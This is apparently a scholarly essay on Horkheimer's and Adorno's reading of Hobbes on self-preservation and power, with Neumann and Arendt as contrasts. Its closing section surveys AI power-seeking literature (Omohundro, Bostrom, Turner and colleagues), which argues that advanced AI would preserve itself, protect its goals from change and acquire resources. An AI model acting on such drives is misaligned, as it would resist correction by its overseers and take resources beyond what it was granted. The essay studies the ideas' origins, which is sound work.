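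This is the clearest place in the book where Horkheimer treats Hobbes as a symptom, and he gives little evidence for this reading. Complaints about greedy clergy were common in the Middle Ages. In Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, written in the late fourteenth century, the Pardoner sells false relics and admits that he preaches only for money. Horkheimer could reply that greed was then one vice among others and had not become the principle on which a whole economy ran. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it he would concede that Hobbes could have learned about the motive from medieval sources.

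In another case Horkheimer accepted Hobbes's reasoning. He thought that Hobbes had made progress on the problem of freedom by separating the freedom to will from the freedom to act. If a master and a slave want the same luxury, the answer to whether their wills are free will be the same for both. Hobbes asked instead what prevents each person from acting. The master can enjoy the luxury, but the slave is put to death for taking it. Horkheimer wrote that anyone who discusses freedom in society has to consider this difference.

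### Bourgeois society as the goal of history

In the chapter on utopias, Horkheimer wrote that Hobbes, Spinoza and the French Enlightenment philosophers openly trusted in bourgeois society, regarding it and its flourishing as the goal of history and its basic laws as eternal laws of nature. Horkheimer partly inferred this, as Hobbes did not describe his own theory in this way. He argued that Hobbes believed in a single unchanging reason, which the Church had hidden and people could now recover. Since the principles it prescribed were in fact those of a society of private property and free competition, Horkheimer concluded that history, for Hobbes, led to that society.

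Horkheimer did not mean this only as criticism, because Hobbes had based the state on the will of the people and given it a rational purpose, while defenders of the feudal order relied on God and tradition. Oxford condemned Hobbes's doctrine after his death, and students there burned his books. Horkheimer also noted that Hobbes wanted the sovereign to make his subjects prosperous through laws that encouraged farming, fishing and navigation and discouraged idleness. He added that, in practice, laws against idleness had forced people without work into manufactories under dreadful conditions.

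Thomas More and Tommaso Campanella, who imagined societies without private property, saw that suffering more clearly than Hobbes did. They blamed property, not human nature, for making people wolves to one another. Yet Horkheimer judged Hobbes and Machiavelli more progressive. He argued that economic development in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries depended on competition, and that common ownership would have stopped it. Hobbes's claim that the new state served everyone was therefore partly true when he made it. It became ideology when later thinkers repeated it without checking whether the state still served everyone.

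The same chapter includes Horkheimer's own explanation of why power became unlimited. In the Middle Ages, he wrote, wealth was mainly a stock of goods to enjoy and did not necessarily give its owner power over other people. In the new economy, the rich owned the workshops, tools, raw materials and ships that others needed to earn a living. Wealth became the power to command people's labour, and this power no longer had any limit. For example, a lord with a full granary can eat only so much, but a mill owner can use this year's profit to employ more people next year. Horkheimer presented this as something the utopians had noticed. This discussion of More and Campanella is the closest he came to the idea of power after power, and he gave ownership rather than fear as the cause.

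### Self-preservation in the essay of 1936

Six years later, in *Egoism and the Freedom Movement*, Horkheimer examined what thinkers of the bourgeois era had believed about human nature. Most of the essay concerns popular leaders such as Cola di Rienzo in fourteenth-century Rome and Savonarola in fifteenth-century Florence, who won the support of the poor for policies that mainly served property owners. Hobbes appears near the beginning, where Horkheimer explains how philosophers came to treat self-preservation as the highest good.

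According to Horkheimer, modern thinkers stopped deriving human nature from the Bible and began to study it as part of natural science. They tried to avoid value judgements but kept one, that perishing is the greatest evil for everything in nature and self-preservation the highest good. He credited this view to Renaissance theories of the emotions, especially those of the physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano and the natural philosopher Bernardino Telesio, who drew on ancient doctrines. Hobbes and Spinoza then worked it out systematically. In a footnote he cites the historians of ideas Wilhelm Dilthey and Bernhard Groethuysen, so he seems to have relied on them for this history.

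He then argued that philosophers had unknowingly modelled this view of nature on their own society. In this view, each thing's self-preservation was "its law and standard", which matched the situation of the bourgeois individual, who had to look after himself in competition with others. Philosophers later applied the view to people again, which made competition seem natural. Similarly, someone who grew up among rival shopkeepers might see the trees in a wood as rivals for light, and conclude from the trees that shopkeepers can't help being rivals.

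The dates pose a problem for Horkheimer, who himself mentions ancient doctrines. The Stoics taught that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself many centuries before bourgeois society existed, so they could not have taken the idea from it. Horkheimer could answer that Renaissance thinkers had many ancient doctrines to choose from and picked the one that suited their world. Even then, the origin of the idea would not show that it was false. Horkheimer made this point himself in 1930, when he wrote that a theory is not proved to be ideology by showing that history has shaped it.

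The passage also counts against treating Hobbes as the source of critical theory's interest in self-preservation. Horkheimer named him as one of the later of four modern thinkers who held the principle. Self-preservation also doesn't by itself require the pursuit of power, since a tortoise preserves itself by withdrawing into its shell. The argument that people will pursue more and more power also needs rivals, distrust and the claim that defence alone will fail. Horkheimer did not mention these in his account of the four thinkers, and he did not quote the sentence about power after power there. He attributed to Hobbes a doctrine of "human nature's dangerous aggressiveness", which leaves out the people in chapter 13 who would be glad to live within modest bounds.

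However, a few pages later Horkheimer used reasoning much like Hobbes's without naming him. He wrote that as economic conflicts sharpened, free competition took on the character of "a permanent state of war, internally and externally". In his account, everyone drawn into this world develops the selfish and hostile sides of their character "in order to survive in a hard reality". In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes also explains hostility by people's situation.

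The war Horkheimer describes continues under a government. He noted that private and criminal law keep the struggle within limits and allow society to function, as Hobbes expected a sovereign to do. Hobbes thought that people who could rely on such laws would no longer be at war. Horkheimer's explanation is closer to Karl Marx's. In his view, the laws protect the competition that makes people enemies, so stronger enforcement cannot end the conflict.

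### The two versions of *The End of Reason*

In *The End of Reason*, the 1941 English version of the essay, Horkheimer described how reason had lost its old content. Philosophers had once believed that reason could discover truth and justice, but sceptics had attacked these claims until only "the optimum adaptation of means to ends" was left. Horkheimer gave the example of dictators who appeal to reason and mean that they have the most tanks. In their view, they were rational enough to build the tanks, and others should be rational enough to give in.

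This is instrumental reason in the sense used in *Eclipse of Reason* six years later. Hobbes would have been an obvious person to cite, because he had defined reason as reckoning. Horkheimer wrote that reason had become "a kind of adding machine", but he connected this with Locke and Kant, and he quoted a definition of reason from Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Hobbes's name does not appear in the 23 pages of the English text or its footnotes.

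Horkheimer does name Hobbes in the German version, "Vernunft und Selbsterhaltung" ("Reason and Self-Preservation"). A Universität Regensburg list of the contents of his collected works dates this text to 1942. *From absolutism to fascism* (Jean, 2019) quotes the same sentence from the English and German versions. In English, Horkheimer wrote that Joseph de Maistre, a French opponent of the Revolution, "preaches forswearing reason for reason's sake". In German, he wrote that de Maistre preaches "mit Hobbes" (with Hobbes) that people should renounce their own judgement for all time, for reasons of reason itself. Jean describes the German text as a translation, which would mean that Horkheimer added the name. But German was his first language, and he may have written the German sentence first and dropped the name from the English.

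In either case, the addition has little to do with power. It refers to the point in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* where people submit their judgements to the sovereign's, after Hobbes has finished explaining why they seek power. It also makes Hobbes sound more extreme than he does in Horkheimer's 1930 book. There, Horkheimer quoted Hobbes's statement that a private person is always free to believe or disbelieve reported miracles in his own mind, because thought is free. Horkheimer called this idea explosive, since private doubts can become public criticism.

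Jean also quotes Horkheimer's 1941 preface for the journal that published *The End of Reason*. In it, Horkheimer said that the fascist leaders cynically changed their ideologies to suit the situation, putting into practice what political theorists "from Machiavelli and Hobbes to Pareto" had taught. He therefore had Hobbes in mind at about the time of the English essay, but as a theorist of how rulers control what people believe.

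The phrase in the English essay that most resembles Hobbes's is "power for power's sake", which Horkheimer used in a passage about the Reformation. He argued that Protestantism taught people to control their impulses and work for distant ends, and that it allied itself with the new economic system. People who had once worked for salvation came to work for work's sake, and to seek profit and power for their own sake. This explanation is closer to Max Weber's account of Protestantism and capitalism than to anything in *Leviathan*.

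The phrase also means something different from Hobbes's. Hobbes was mainly describing people who seek power as a means to other ends, as a family saves money to buy food after a bad harvest. Horkheimer was describing a society in which people seek power for its own sake, as a miser keeps his gold even while he starves.

Horkheimer described one struggle for power that keeps growing. He compared large monopolies with criminal rackets, which plunder the people they claim to protect. As policing became more centralised, a racket could no longer survive on small bribes and a few gunmen. It had to make expensive alliances with political organisations, which paid off only if it did not have to share the spoils with other rackets. Large companies faced similar pressure from the huge investments that modern technology required, and their struggle grew into one for world conquest, with only "periods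 of precarious compromise". Horkheimer did not mention *Leviathan* in this passage, but these competitors, like Hobbes's kings, cannot safely stop at a moderate size. They keep expanding because of the cost of investment, whereas Hobbes's kings do so because they fear attack.

Horkheimer's claim that self-preservation "has lost its 'self'" takes him even further from Hobbes. He argued that a person's sense of being the same individual over time had depended on secure property. The owner of a small business could plan for old age and for his heirs, which connected his past to his future. Horkheimer thought monopolies and fascism had destroyed the owner's independence, so that people now had to react quickly, follow orders and get through the day. He asked to whom an action could still be useful if nobody remained the same person through life.

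This is a problem for the usefulness argument in particular. Hobbes's man wants to secure the way to his future desires, but someone who no longer thinks of next year's desires as his own has little reason to gather the means to satisfy them. Horkheimer argued that the person Hobbes had described was disappearing. He saw some hope in this as well as horror, because people who had learned to live without property or a settled self might realise that they could also do without the interests that still set them against each other. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that only a power strong enough to frighten everyone could bring peace.

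### Does Hobbes speak for a market society?

Horkheimer's approach depends on the premise that Hobbes drew his picture of people from a society of competing owners. The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson made the best-known case for this in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962). He argued that Hobbes's state of nature describes how the people of Hobbes's own society, with the desires they had acquired there, would behave if nobody enforced the law, rather than how primitive people lived.

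Macpherson then asked in what kind of society even moderate people would have to keep seeking more power over others. Where custom fixes everyone's rank and work, most people have no need to compete. Where independent producers sell their goods but not their labour, someone who is content with his income can stay as he is. Competition draws everyone in only where labour is also for sale, in what Macpherson called a "possessive market society".

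Suppose a weaver is content with one loom. If guild rules allow each master only one, he can stop there. Without such rules, a rival can buy ten looms, hire people to work them and sell cloth more cheaply. The weaver must then expand too or end up working for his rival. This is a peaceful version of the security argument, because the weaver seeks more only to keep what he has.

Macpherson found support in Hobbes's language. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that a man's value is "as of all other things, his Price", meaning what others would give for the use of his power. In chapter 15, he held that the just value of a thing is whatever the parties to a contract agree to give for it. In chapter 24, he called labour a commodity that people can exchange like any other.

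In "The Social Origins of Hobbes's Political Thought" (1965), the British historian Keith Thomas argued that Hobbes's outlook was much less bourgeois than Macpherson claimed and owed much to an aristocratic world in which men competed for honour. Hobbes spent most of his adult life in the service of the Cavendish family, the earls of Devonshire. The chapter of *Leviathan* that defines a person's worth as his price also discusses duels, coats of arms and the origins of noble titles. In chapter 13, men fight over a smile or a different opinion, which is more typical of courtiers than of shopkeepers.

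Hobbes's economic views also fit badly with the idea that he spoke for the market. He denied that subjects have any property right that excludes the sovereign, and he gave the sovereign control over the distribution of land and over foreign trade. He wanted the state, rather than private charity, to support people who could not work. In *Behemoth*, he wrote scornfully that merchants' only glory is to grow excessively rich, and that they make the poor sell their labour at prices the merchants set. Horkheimer quoted *Behemoth* at length on priests in 1930 but did not mention this passage. He recognised, though, that Hobbes gave the state a large role in the economy, and his explanation was that trade and industry were still too weak to do without its help.

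Macpherson's reading explains well why a moderate person in a market has to keep competing, but it does not show that Hobbes needed a market to reach his conclusion. Hobbes used kings as his example when he explained the sentence about power after power. In 1629 he had published a translation of Thucydides, in which Athenian envoys say that fear, honour and profit led their city to build and keep its empire. Hobbes listed almost the same three causes of conflict in *Leviathan*, and Athens was not the kind of society Macpherson described. Both a market in labour and rivalry between armed states produce the endless pursuit of power. Hobbes's argument therefore can't be only a symptom of bourgeois society, even if that society made it seem more convincing.

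The philosopher Hannah Arendt shared Horkheimer's view of Hobbes as a bourgeois thinker, but she made much more use of Hobbes's argument about power. As Jean recounts, Arendt wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that the accumulation of capital needs a never-ending accumulation of power, and that Hobbes had therefore foreshadowed imperialism. She put the endless pursuit of power at the centre of Hobbes's thought, which Horkheimer had not done in his discussions of Hobbes in 1930 and 1936.

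### How much of the argument Horkheimer took over

Horkheimer had studied Hobbes, so he easily meets the first of Skinner's conditions for influence. In 1930 he listed *De Cive*, *Leviathan*, *De Homine* and *Behemoth* as the works he was considering. The condition that their doctrines be truly similar is much harder to meet. Horkheimer never accepted that all people seek power without end, and his theory of history was incompatible with any claim about all people at all times.

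Horkheimer could have accepted a more limited claim, that people who have to compete as private owners must keep increasing their power to protect what they have. The 1936 essay's passage about permanent war and the 1941 comparison with rackets both come close to this. They follow the pattern of Hobbes's security argument, with economic competition in place of the missing sovereign. Horkheimer did not credit Hobbes with the pattern, and he could have found it in Marx, who described capitalists as having to expand or go under. Hobbes may still have been the source, because Horkheimer had summarised the state of nature in print six years before the first of these passages. But that summary left out the step that the later passages would have needed to borrow.

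The evidence that Horkheimer borrowed from Hobbes is stronger on other subjects than on power. He took from Hobbes a way of thinking about freedom that starts from the obstacles people face, and an early form of the question of who profits from a belief. He corrected both and used them in his own reasoning. On self-preservation, he cited Hobbes as one representative of a doctrine that others had begun. On power, he used Hobbes mostly as evidence about the society he was criticising, so it seems unlikely that the argument in these essays came directly from Hobbes. A draft, letter or reading note in which Horkheimer worked through the "power after power" sentence would be a good reason to change that judgement.

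## Hobbes in Dialectic of Enlightenment, and the objections of Neumann

Horkheimer gave self-preservation its largest role in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1947), which he and Adorno wrote in California during the Second World War. They completed almost all of the text in 1944 and published it in Amsterdam three years later. They tried to explain why humanity was "sinking into a new kind of barbarism" when its economy could have supported a more just world. They used "enlightenment" to mean any advance of thought that aims to free people from fear and make them masters of the world, so their account starts long before the eighteenth century.

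### How self-preservation turns into self-destruction

The argument begins with fear of nature. In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the book's first chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno describe magicians who imitated demons to frighten or placate them. Scientists replaced magic with prediction and control, and people came to treat nature as raw material. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experiment, is the chapter's model for this attitude, because he valued knowledge for what people could do with it. By that standard, anything people cannot calculate or use looks like superstition.

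The same standard undermines ideas that enlightened people wanted to keep. In his 1946 lecture *Reason Against Itself*, Horkheimer gave the example of Voltaire, who believed that God had given everyone a principle of justice, as he had given feathers to the birds. Voltaire also accepted Locke's theory of knowledge. Horkheimer thought nobody could consistently hold both views, because the scientific reasoning that gets rid of gods and demons also gets rid of universal moral principles.

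Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that once reason can no longer rank people's desires, self-preservation "seems to offer the most plausible maxims for action". They did not fully explain why it should win. If reason cannot judge ends, a parent who dies saving a child has made no mistake. Self-preservation probably wins because people have to stay alive to satisfy most of their other desires. This resembles Hobbes's usefulness argument, with life in place of power. Horkheimer and Adorno also pointed to the free economy, which gave self-preservation "free rein" and in which someone who neglects his own interests is likely to be ruined.

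Horkheimer and Adorno thought that people had to create a self, through discipline, before they could preserve one. Their illustration is a scene from the *Odyssey*. Nobody who hears the Sirens' song can escape them, so Odysseus plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has himself tied to the mast, where he can hear the song but not follow it. In their reading, Odysseus is a landowner and the rowers are his workers, and all of them give up happiness to stay alive.

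If people must always give up something they want in order to survive, less and less remains of the person trying to survive. Horkheimer and Adorno thought the modern economy had taken this to its limit, because people had to fit themselves to its machinery "body and soul". A clerk who never says what he thinks may keep his job for thirty years but end up with no opinions of his own. For those at the top, they wrote, self-preservation means "the fascist struggle for power", and for everyone else it means "adaptation to injustice at any price". They thought self-preservation could by then no longer be distinguished from self-destruction.

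This conclusion combines two kinds of destruction. The clerk lives but loses his character, while a soldier dies in a war that his rulers started to stay in power. The story of Odysseus helps to explain only the clerk's loss. To explain the soldier's death, Horkheimer and Adorno needed the further claim that once reason can't be used to judge ends, it will be used for the ends of whoever controls it.

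### Subjective and objective reason

Horkheimer restated the theory for English-speaking readers in *Eclipse of Reason*. Schmidt (2007), in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*, reports that Horkheimer had doubts about the result. While dictating the lectures on which he based the book, he told a friend that they were "almost a crime" next to a page of his own texts.

In the book, Horkheimer called instrumental reason "subjective reason" because it serves the interests of a subject, either a person or a community. People can use it to compare two aims only if both are means to a third. For example, a student can use it to work out whether law or medicine pays better. To decide whether money matters more than helping people, she would have to name a further goal that both would serve.

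Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists held the older conception, which Horkheimer called "objective reason". They thought the world itself has a rational order, which includes the proper aims of human life. They also considered self-interest. Plato, for example, argued in the *Republic* that someone who lives by objective reason also lives happily. Horkheimer accepted that both kinds of reason had existed from the beginning, but complained that the subjective kind had displaced the objective.

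Hobbes's view of reason as reckoning puts him on the subjective side. But Horkheimer looked to Locke instead, as he had in 1941, and associated the definition with English thinkers "since the days of John Locke".

Horkheimer gave the example of powerful economic groups that would benefit from abolishing majority rule and setting up a dictatorship. He argued that subjective reason provides no grounds for objecting, and that if the groups had a real chance of success "they would simply be foolish not to take it". Hobbes's Fool reasons in the same way about breaking covenants. Hobbes replied that breaking them is a foolish risk, but this reply is too weak for Horkheimer's purposes, because a group with enough military force could weigh the risk and still go ahead.

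However, Horkheimer did not think that going back to Plato could solve the problem. "There is no intellectual way back," he said in the 1946 lecture. His criticism of subjective reason may be correct, but it does not supply the argument against dictatorship that he found missing.

### Hobbes among the "somber writers"

Hobbes appears in a chapter on morality that compares Immanuel Kant with the Marquis de Sade, the eighteenth-century author of violent pornographic novels. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that rulers conspiring against their peoples had found enlightened thinking useful ever since Machiavelli and Hobbes. They used Hobbes's name only to mark the start of this tradition, and did not support the claim with anything from *Leviathan*. Their evidence is a quotation from a prince in one of Sade's novels, who wants to replace the fear of hell with extremely severe penal laws for the poor.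 He adds that a government should have the means to exterminate the people if it fears them.

Three pages later, Horkheimer and Adorno place Hobbes among "the somber writers of the early bourgeois period", along with Machiavelli and Bernard Mandeville, the Dutch-born satirist who wrote *The Fable of the Bees*. They credit all three with defending egoism while recognising that it made society destructive. Later writers, whom Jean identifies as economists such as Adam Smith, taught instead that private interests work together for the good of all. Mandeville fits this contrast badly, because his hive prospers thanks to the vices of its bees. Hobbes fits it better, since people in his state of nature bring about a war by looking after themselves.

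This passage connects Hobbes most closely to the book's main argument, because it credits him with seeing that self-preservation can defeat itself. But it does not explain how he reached that conclusion. Neither passage discusses the desire for "power after power", distrust between rivals or the advantage of striking first.

In *The Entwinement of Myth and Enlightenment* (1982), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that "dark writers" such as Hobbes had always appealed to Horkheimer, and that their works still had ties to Marx's social theory. In his view, Horkheimer and Adorno turned to Sade and Nietzsche, who broke those ties, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. If so, Hobbes mattered less to this book than to Horkheimer's earlier work.

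In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno took the "true maxim" of Western civilisation from the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who wrote that the effort to preserve oneself is "the first and only basis of virtue". *Leviathan* had an equally famous sentence, but Spinoza's suited them better because it makes self-preservation the measure of what is good, which is their subject. It does not mention power, rivals or a need for more, so their use of it is not evidence that they took Hobbes's argument about power.

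### Hobbes and Horkheimer compared

Hobbes and Horkheimer meant different things by the "self" that people try to preserve. Hobbes mostly meant a living person, although Jean points out that Hobbes, in chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, wanted the state to provide the "contentments of life" as well as bare survival. Horkheimer and Adorno included the ego. The clerk who gave up his opinions has therefore preserved himself by Hobbes's standard but not by theirs. This is how they could conclude that self-preservation had become self-destruction in cases where Hobbes would have thought it had succeeded.

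In Hobbes's account, self-preservation defeats itself because rivals respond to each other. Self-destruction in Horkheimer and Adorno's sense doesn't need a rival. Odysseus, for example, would have to resist the Sirens even if no other human were alive.

The two accounts also start from different fears, Hobbes's from fear of other people and Horkheimer and Adorno's from fear of nature. Fear of nature doesn't obviously lead to an endless pursuit of control, since a family that fears only bad weather can stop storing grain once its granary is full. Horkheimer and Adorno explained why the pursuit is endless by arguing that people are themselves part of nature. To master it, they have to suppress their own impulses, and they remain afraid of slipping back into the state they struggled to escape. This explanation differs from the security argument, whether or not it is convincing as psychology.

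Horkheimer had moved closer to Hobbes on whether all this belongs to nature or to history. In 1930 he had criticised Hobbes for treating the character of bourgeois people as human nature. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, he and Adorno called the *Odyssey* an early document of "bourgeois Western civilization", and listed the slave-owner, the entrepreneur and the administrator as successive forms of the bourgeois. They also wrote that human beings "have always had to choose" between submitting to nature and subjecting nature to the self, which is almost as general as Hobbes's claim about all mankind. Their account remained partly historical, because Odysseus can listen to the Sirens' song only while other men row for him. But if "bourgeois" covers nearly three thousand years, Horkheimer's complaint against Hobbes is much weaker.

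Horkheimer and Adorno differ from Hobbes most on the remedy. In Hobbes, frightened people save themselves by creating a sovereign, whereas in Horkheimer and Adorno's account the "totality of the bourgeois order" swallows both society and the self. Jean thinks they distort Hobbes when they attribute this view to him, because he placed the destruction in the state of nature and offered the state as the way out.

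Jean thinks Horkheimer and Adorno read Hobbes through Sigmund Freud. In *The Future of an Illusion*, Freud argued that every civilisation depends on coercion and on people giving up their instincts, whereas Hobbes had asked them to give up a right. When Anna accepts a sovereign, she gives up her right to take Ben's field, but she may go on wanting it. On Freud's view, she also has to suppress that desire, and this damages her. If Horkheimer and Adorno replaced the right with the instinct, they would see Hobbes's contract as the beginning of self-destruction. Jean adds that, in their view, people who have suppressed their nature later take revenge on civilisation, for instance by persecuting Jews.

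Horkheimer and Adorno knew Freud's work and discussed his theory of magic in their first chapter. But Jean's evidence that Freud shaped their reading of Hobbes is mostly that the reading resembles Freud's ideas, and they could have learned about the harm of suppressing instincts from Nietzsche, whom they discussed at length. The charge that they distorted Hobbes doesn't depend on Freud's influence. It is partly fair, because Hobbes did think that individuals gain from the state. But he also named the state after a sea monster and wanted everyone to fear it. Jean notes that in the German text the somber writers "praised" the bourgeois order, where the English translation has "exposed". On the German wording, Hobbes recognises that the state is terrifying and recommends it anyway, which is close to his position in *Leviathan*.

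### Neumann's opposing view

Franz Neumann, a lawyer who had worked for Germany's Social Democrats, was another member of the Institute in exile. In *Behemoth* (1942), his study of the Nazi regime, he used Hobbes as a contrast to it. He was not replying to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which did not yet exist, but he rejected the connection it makes between Hobbes and fascism.

Neumann named his book after Hobbes's *Behemoth*, itself named after a biblical monster. In his opening note, which the journalist Holger Pauler quotes, he wrote that National Socialism was, or was becoming, "a non-state, a chaos, a rule of lawlessness and anarchy". A Leviathan, by contrast, is a real state. As Jean reports, Neumann wrote that it swallows society but "does not swallow all of it". He argued that its power rests on consent and that its justification is rational, so it is incompatible with a system that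 completely sacrifices the individual.

Neumann had defended this view of Hobbes earlier in the Institute's journal. In 1937, he accepted that law, for Hobbes, is whatever the sovereign wills, but argued that Hobbes's state itself rests on a natural law that is also reason, because its content is the preservation of human life. In a later essay, he added that the court and the ruling classes of the time had rejected Hobbes because his materialism gave them no ideology to hide behind. This fits poorly with the suggestion that Hobbes helped rulers to conspire against their peoples.

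Neumann mistakenly described the sovereign's power as part of a bargain, which the sovereign forfeits by failing to keep order. Jean corrects him, because the subjects make the covenant with one another. The sovereign is not a party to it, has promised nothing, and so can't break it. But Hobbes also held that subjects owe no obedience once the sovereign stops protecting them, so Neumann's conclusion still largely holds.

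Jean also argues, less persuasively, that Neumann understood reason in Hobbes as universal rather than instrumental. Horkheimer's definition of subjective reason covers the preservation of a whole community as well as that of one person. By that definition, a state that exists to keep everyone alive is still an instrument. Neumann's stronger point is that it matters whose preservation the instrument serves. A government that must protect all its subjects has a limit that a government serving only its leaders lacks. Horkheimer could reply that the limit will hold only as long as powerful people find it useful.

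Hobbes's text gives both of them some support. Hobbes allows a subject to resist a sovereign who tries to kill him, which no totalitarian government would accept. But as Arendt pointed out, he does not allow anyone else to defend that subject by force, even if the subject is innocent.

The Marxist philosopher Karl Korsch (1942) had another objection to Neumann's title, writing in a review that it led readers to expect a book that painted society before the Nazis all white and Nazism all black. That contrast would hide how far earlier capitalism had prepared the way for Nazism. Horkheimer and Adorno shared this concern, which is the best reason for preferring their approach, but a historian can trace fascism to capitalism without tracing it to Hobbes.

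Neumann's position shows that critical theory had no single view of Hobbes. Schmidt describes how Columbia University's sociologists, who had brought the Institute to New York, came to rate Neumann above Horkheimer. Horkheimer, meanwhile, was trying to end Neumann's connection with the Institute to save money. In a letter, Horkheimer said he respected Neumann's ideas but that they were "in no way typical of our work". The quarrel was about money and standing as well as theory, and Schmidt does not link it to Hobbes.

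### Arendt and the sentence about power

Hannah Arendt also fled Nazi Germany, but she never belonged to the Institute. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she asked how the imperialism of 1884 to 1914 had prepared the way for totalitarian rule. She called Hobbes the only great philosopher the bourgeoisie could rightly claim as its own.

Her argument starts from a new bourgeois view of wealth as a process of becoming ever wealthier, rather than as a stock of things to use. Owners die and opportunities at home run out, but a state can outlive its members and open new territory by force. In the late nineteenth century, investors with more capital than they could profitably use at home sent it abroad, and governments then sent soldiers and police to protect it. In less than twenty years, Britain's colonial possessions grew by 4.5 million square miles and 66 million people. In her view,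 Hobbes had seen three centuries earlier that property and power would have to grow together. She thought the process would end in disaster, because a state that had conquered the whole earth would have nothing left to take and could only destroy itself.

Arendt quoted both Hobbes's phrase about power after power and the reason he gave for it, that a man "cannot assure" what he has without acquiring more. She called this reason "perfectly true" for the new class. She applied the same reasoning to the state Hobbes described, writing that "only by acquiring more power can it guarantee the status quo". Horkheimer had left this reasoning out of his 1930 summary of the state of nature, so Arendt is closer than he is to Hobbes's sentence.

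Arendt changed what Hobbes's sentence explains. Hobbes's man needs more power because other people may take what he has. Arendt's state has enemies too, but it also needs more power because a community held together only by power would decay in peacetime. Hobbes did not think so. He created the sovereign to bring peace, and in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he listed the "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases of a commonwealth. Arendt also reversed the order of his argument, claiming that he had started from the kind of state the bourgeoisie needed and then invented people to fit it.

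Von Redecker (2022) reports in *Authoritarian Accumulation* that other scholars have called Arendt's reading "crude" and "biased". Von Redecker defends much of it, but faults Arendt for writing about people under a sovereign as though "the civil war never ended". In effect, Arendt has Anna and Ben still competing for power after a ruler has made it safe to stop. Von Redecker replies on Arendt's behalf that the sovereign restrains people only from outside, so their desire for more persists after the contract. This reply works for insatiable people, but not for those in chapter 13 who would be glad to live within modest bounds.

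Von Redecker also connects the economic half of Arendt's argument with Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist economist who held that capitalism must keep expanding into new territory. Arendt thus combined a sentence from Hobbes with a theory of capital that was not his. Hobbes's influence on her is easy to see because she quoted the sentence and reasoned from it. But her book came out four years after *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, so Horkheimer and Adorno could not have learned the argument from it.

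## Whom writers on power-seeking AI cite

Arendt openly uses Hobbes's sentence about power after power, but nothing comparable appears in Bostrom's 2012 paper, the best-known theorem about power-seeking, or two recent papers that examine the argument closely. These works mostly credit earlier writers on AI.

### The main papers

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (posted in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless someone counteracts them. According to the abstract, a system that pursues goals will try to understand and improve itself. As it improves, it will clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the system wants them. It will then try to act as economists expect a rational agent to, and in almost all cases it will protect its utility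 function from change. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The abstract refers to "rational economic behavior" but not to Hobbes or to power.

Omohundro gave a shorter version on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013). He argued that most goals require matter, energy or computing, and that more of these usually leads to better results, so a rational system will seek resources whatever its goal is. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. This is Hobbes's argument that power is useful, applied to resources, and it doesn't depend on a rival who might take them away.

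Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited the idea to two "pioneering" papers by Omohundro but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He wrote instead of "convergent instrumental values" and discussed five of them: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. This change took the argument further from Hobbes's wording, since a "restless desire" is the kind of inner urge that Bostrom wanted to leave out.

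Bostrom did discuss one philosopher of Hobbes's era or the century after, David Hume, but in connection with the orthogonality thesis. One might object to that thesis that a very intelligent machine would work out what is good and therefore want it. Hume's theory of motivation provides an answer, because Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom added that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, since an agent might, for example, have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs inclined it to do. For instrumental convergence, he credited Omohundro and referred readers to a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers.

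Bostrom's paper and Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* both use the phrase "objective reason", but this looks like the chance similarity of terminology that Skinner warned about. Horkheimer used the phrase for the kind of reason that instrumental reason had displaced, and Bostrom did not cite him. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguished this from being fully rational with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who never cares about pain that he will suffer on a future Tuesday. Bostrom wrote that such a man could be highly intelligent even if he lacked some sensitivity to "objective reason".

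Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its most influential mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They attributed the hypothesis that intelligent agents seek power to Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also mentioned Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who had imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. For parallels outside AI, they cited a branch of economics that studies which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and the biology of traits such as flight that evolved more than once.

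| Work | Does it name Hobbes? | Main credits for the argument | Usual term for what agents seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Not in the abstract | Economic ideas of rational behaviour | Self-protection, resources |
| Bostrom | No | Omohundro; Hume is a comparison for the orthogonality thesis | Convergent instrumental values |
| Turner and colleagues | Not in the main text or references | Omohundro, Bostrom, Russell | Power |
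| Tarsney | No | Omohundro, Bostrom | Power |
| Thorstad | No | Omohundro, Bostrom, Carlsmith, Turner and colleagues | Power |

### What the missing citations show

These five papers are not independent evidence of where the argument came from, because the later writers had a more recent source to cite. If Omohundro had taken the argument from *Leviathan*, Bostrom could still have learned it from Omohundro and had no reason to mention Hobbes. The same is true of everyone who learned it from Bostrom. Omohundro's reading therefore matters much more to the question of origin than any citation after 2012.

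Even an early writer's failure to mention Hobbes is only weak evidence that the writer did not take the argument from him. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a writer took the argument from Hobbes, that writers who did so name him 30 per cent of the time, and that other writers name him 5 per cent of the time. Finding no mention of Hobbes then lowers that probability from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent. The figures are invented, but the change stays small unless writers who borrow an argument nearly always name its source.

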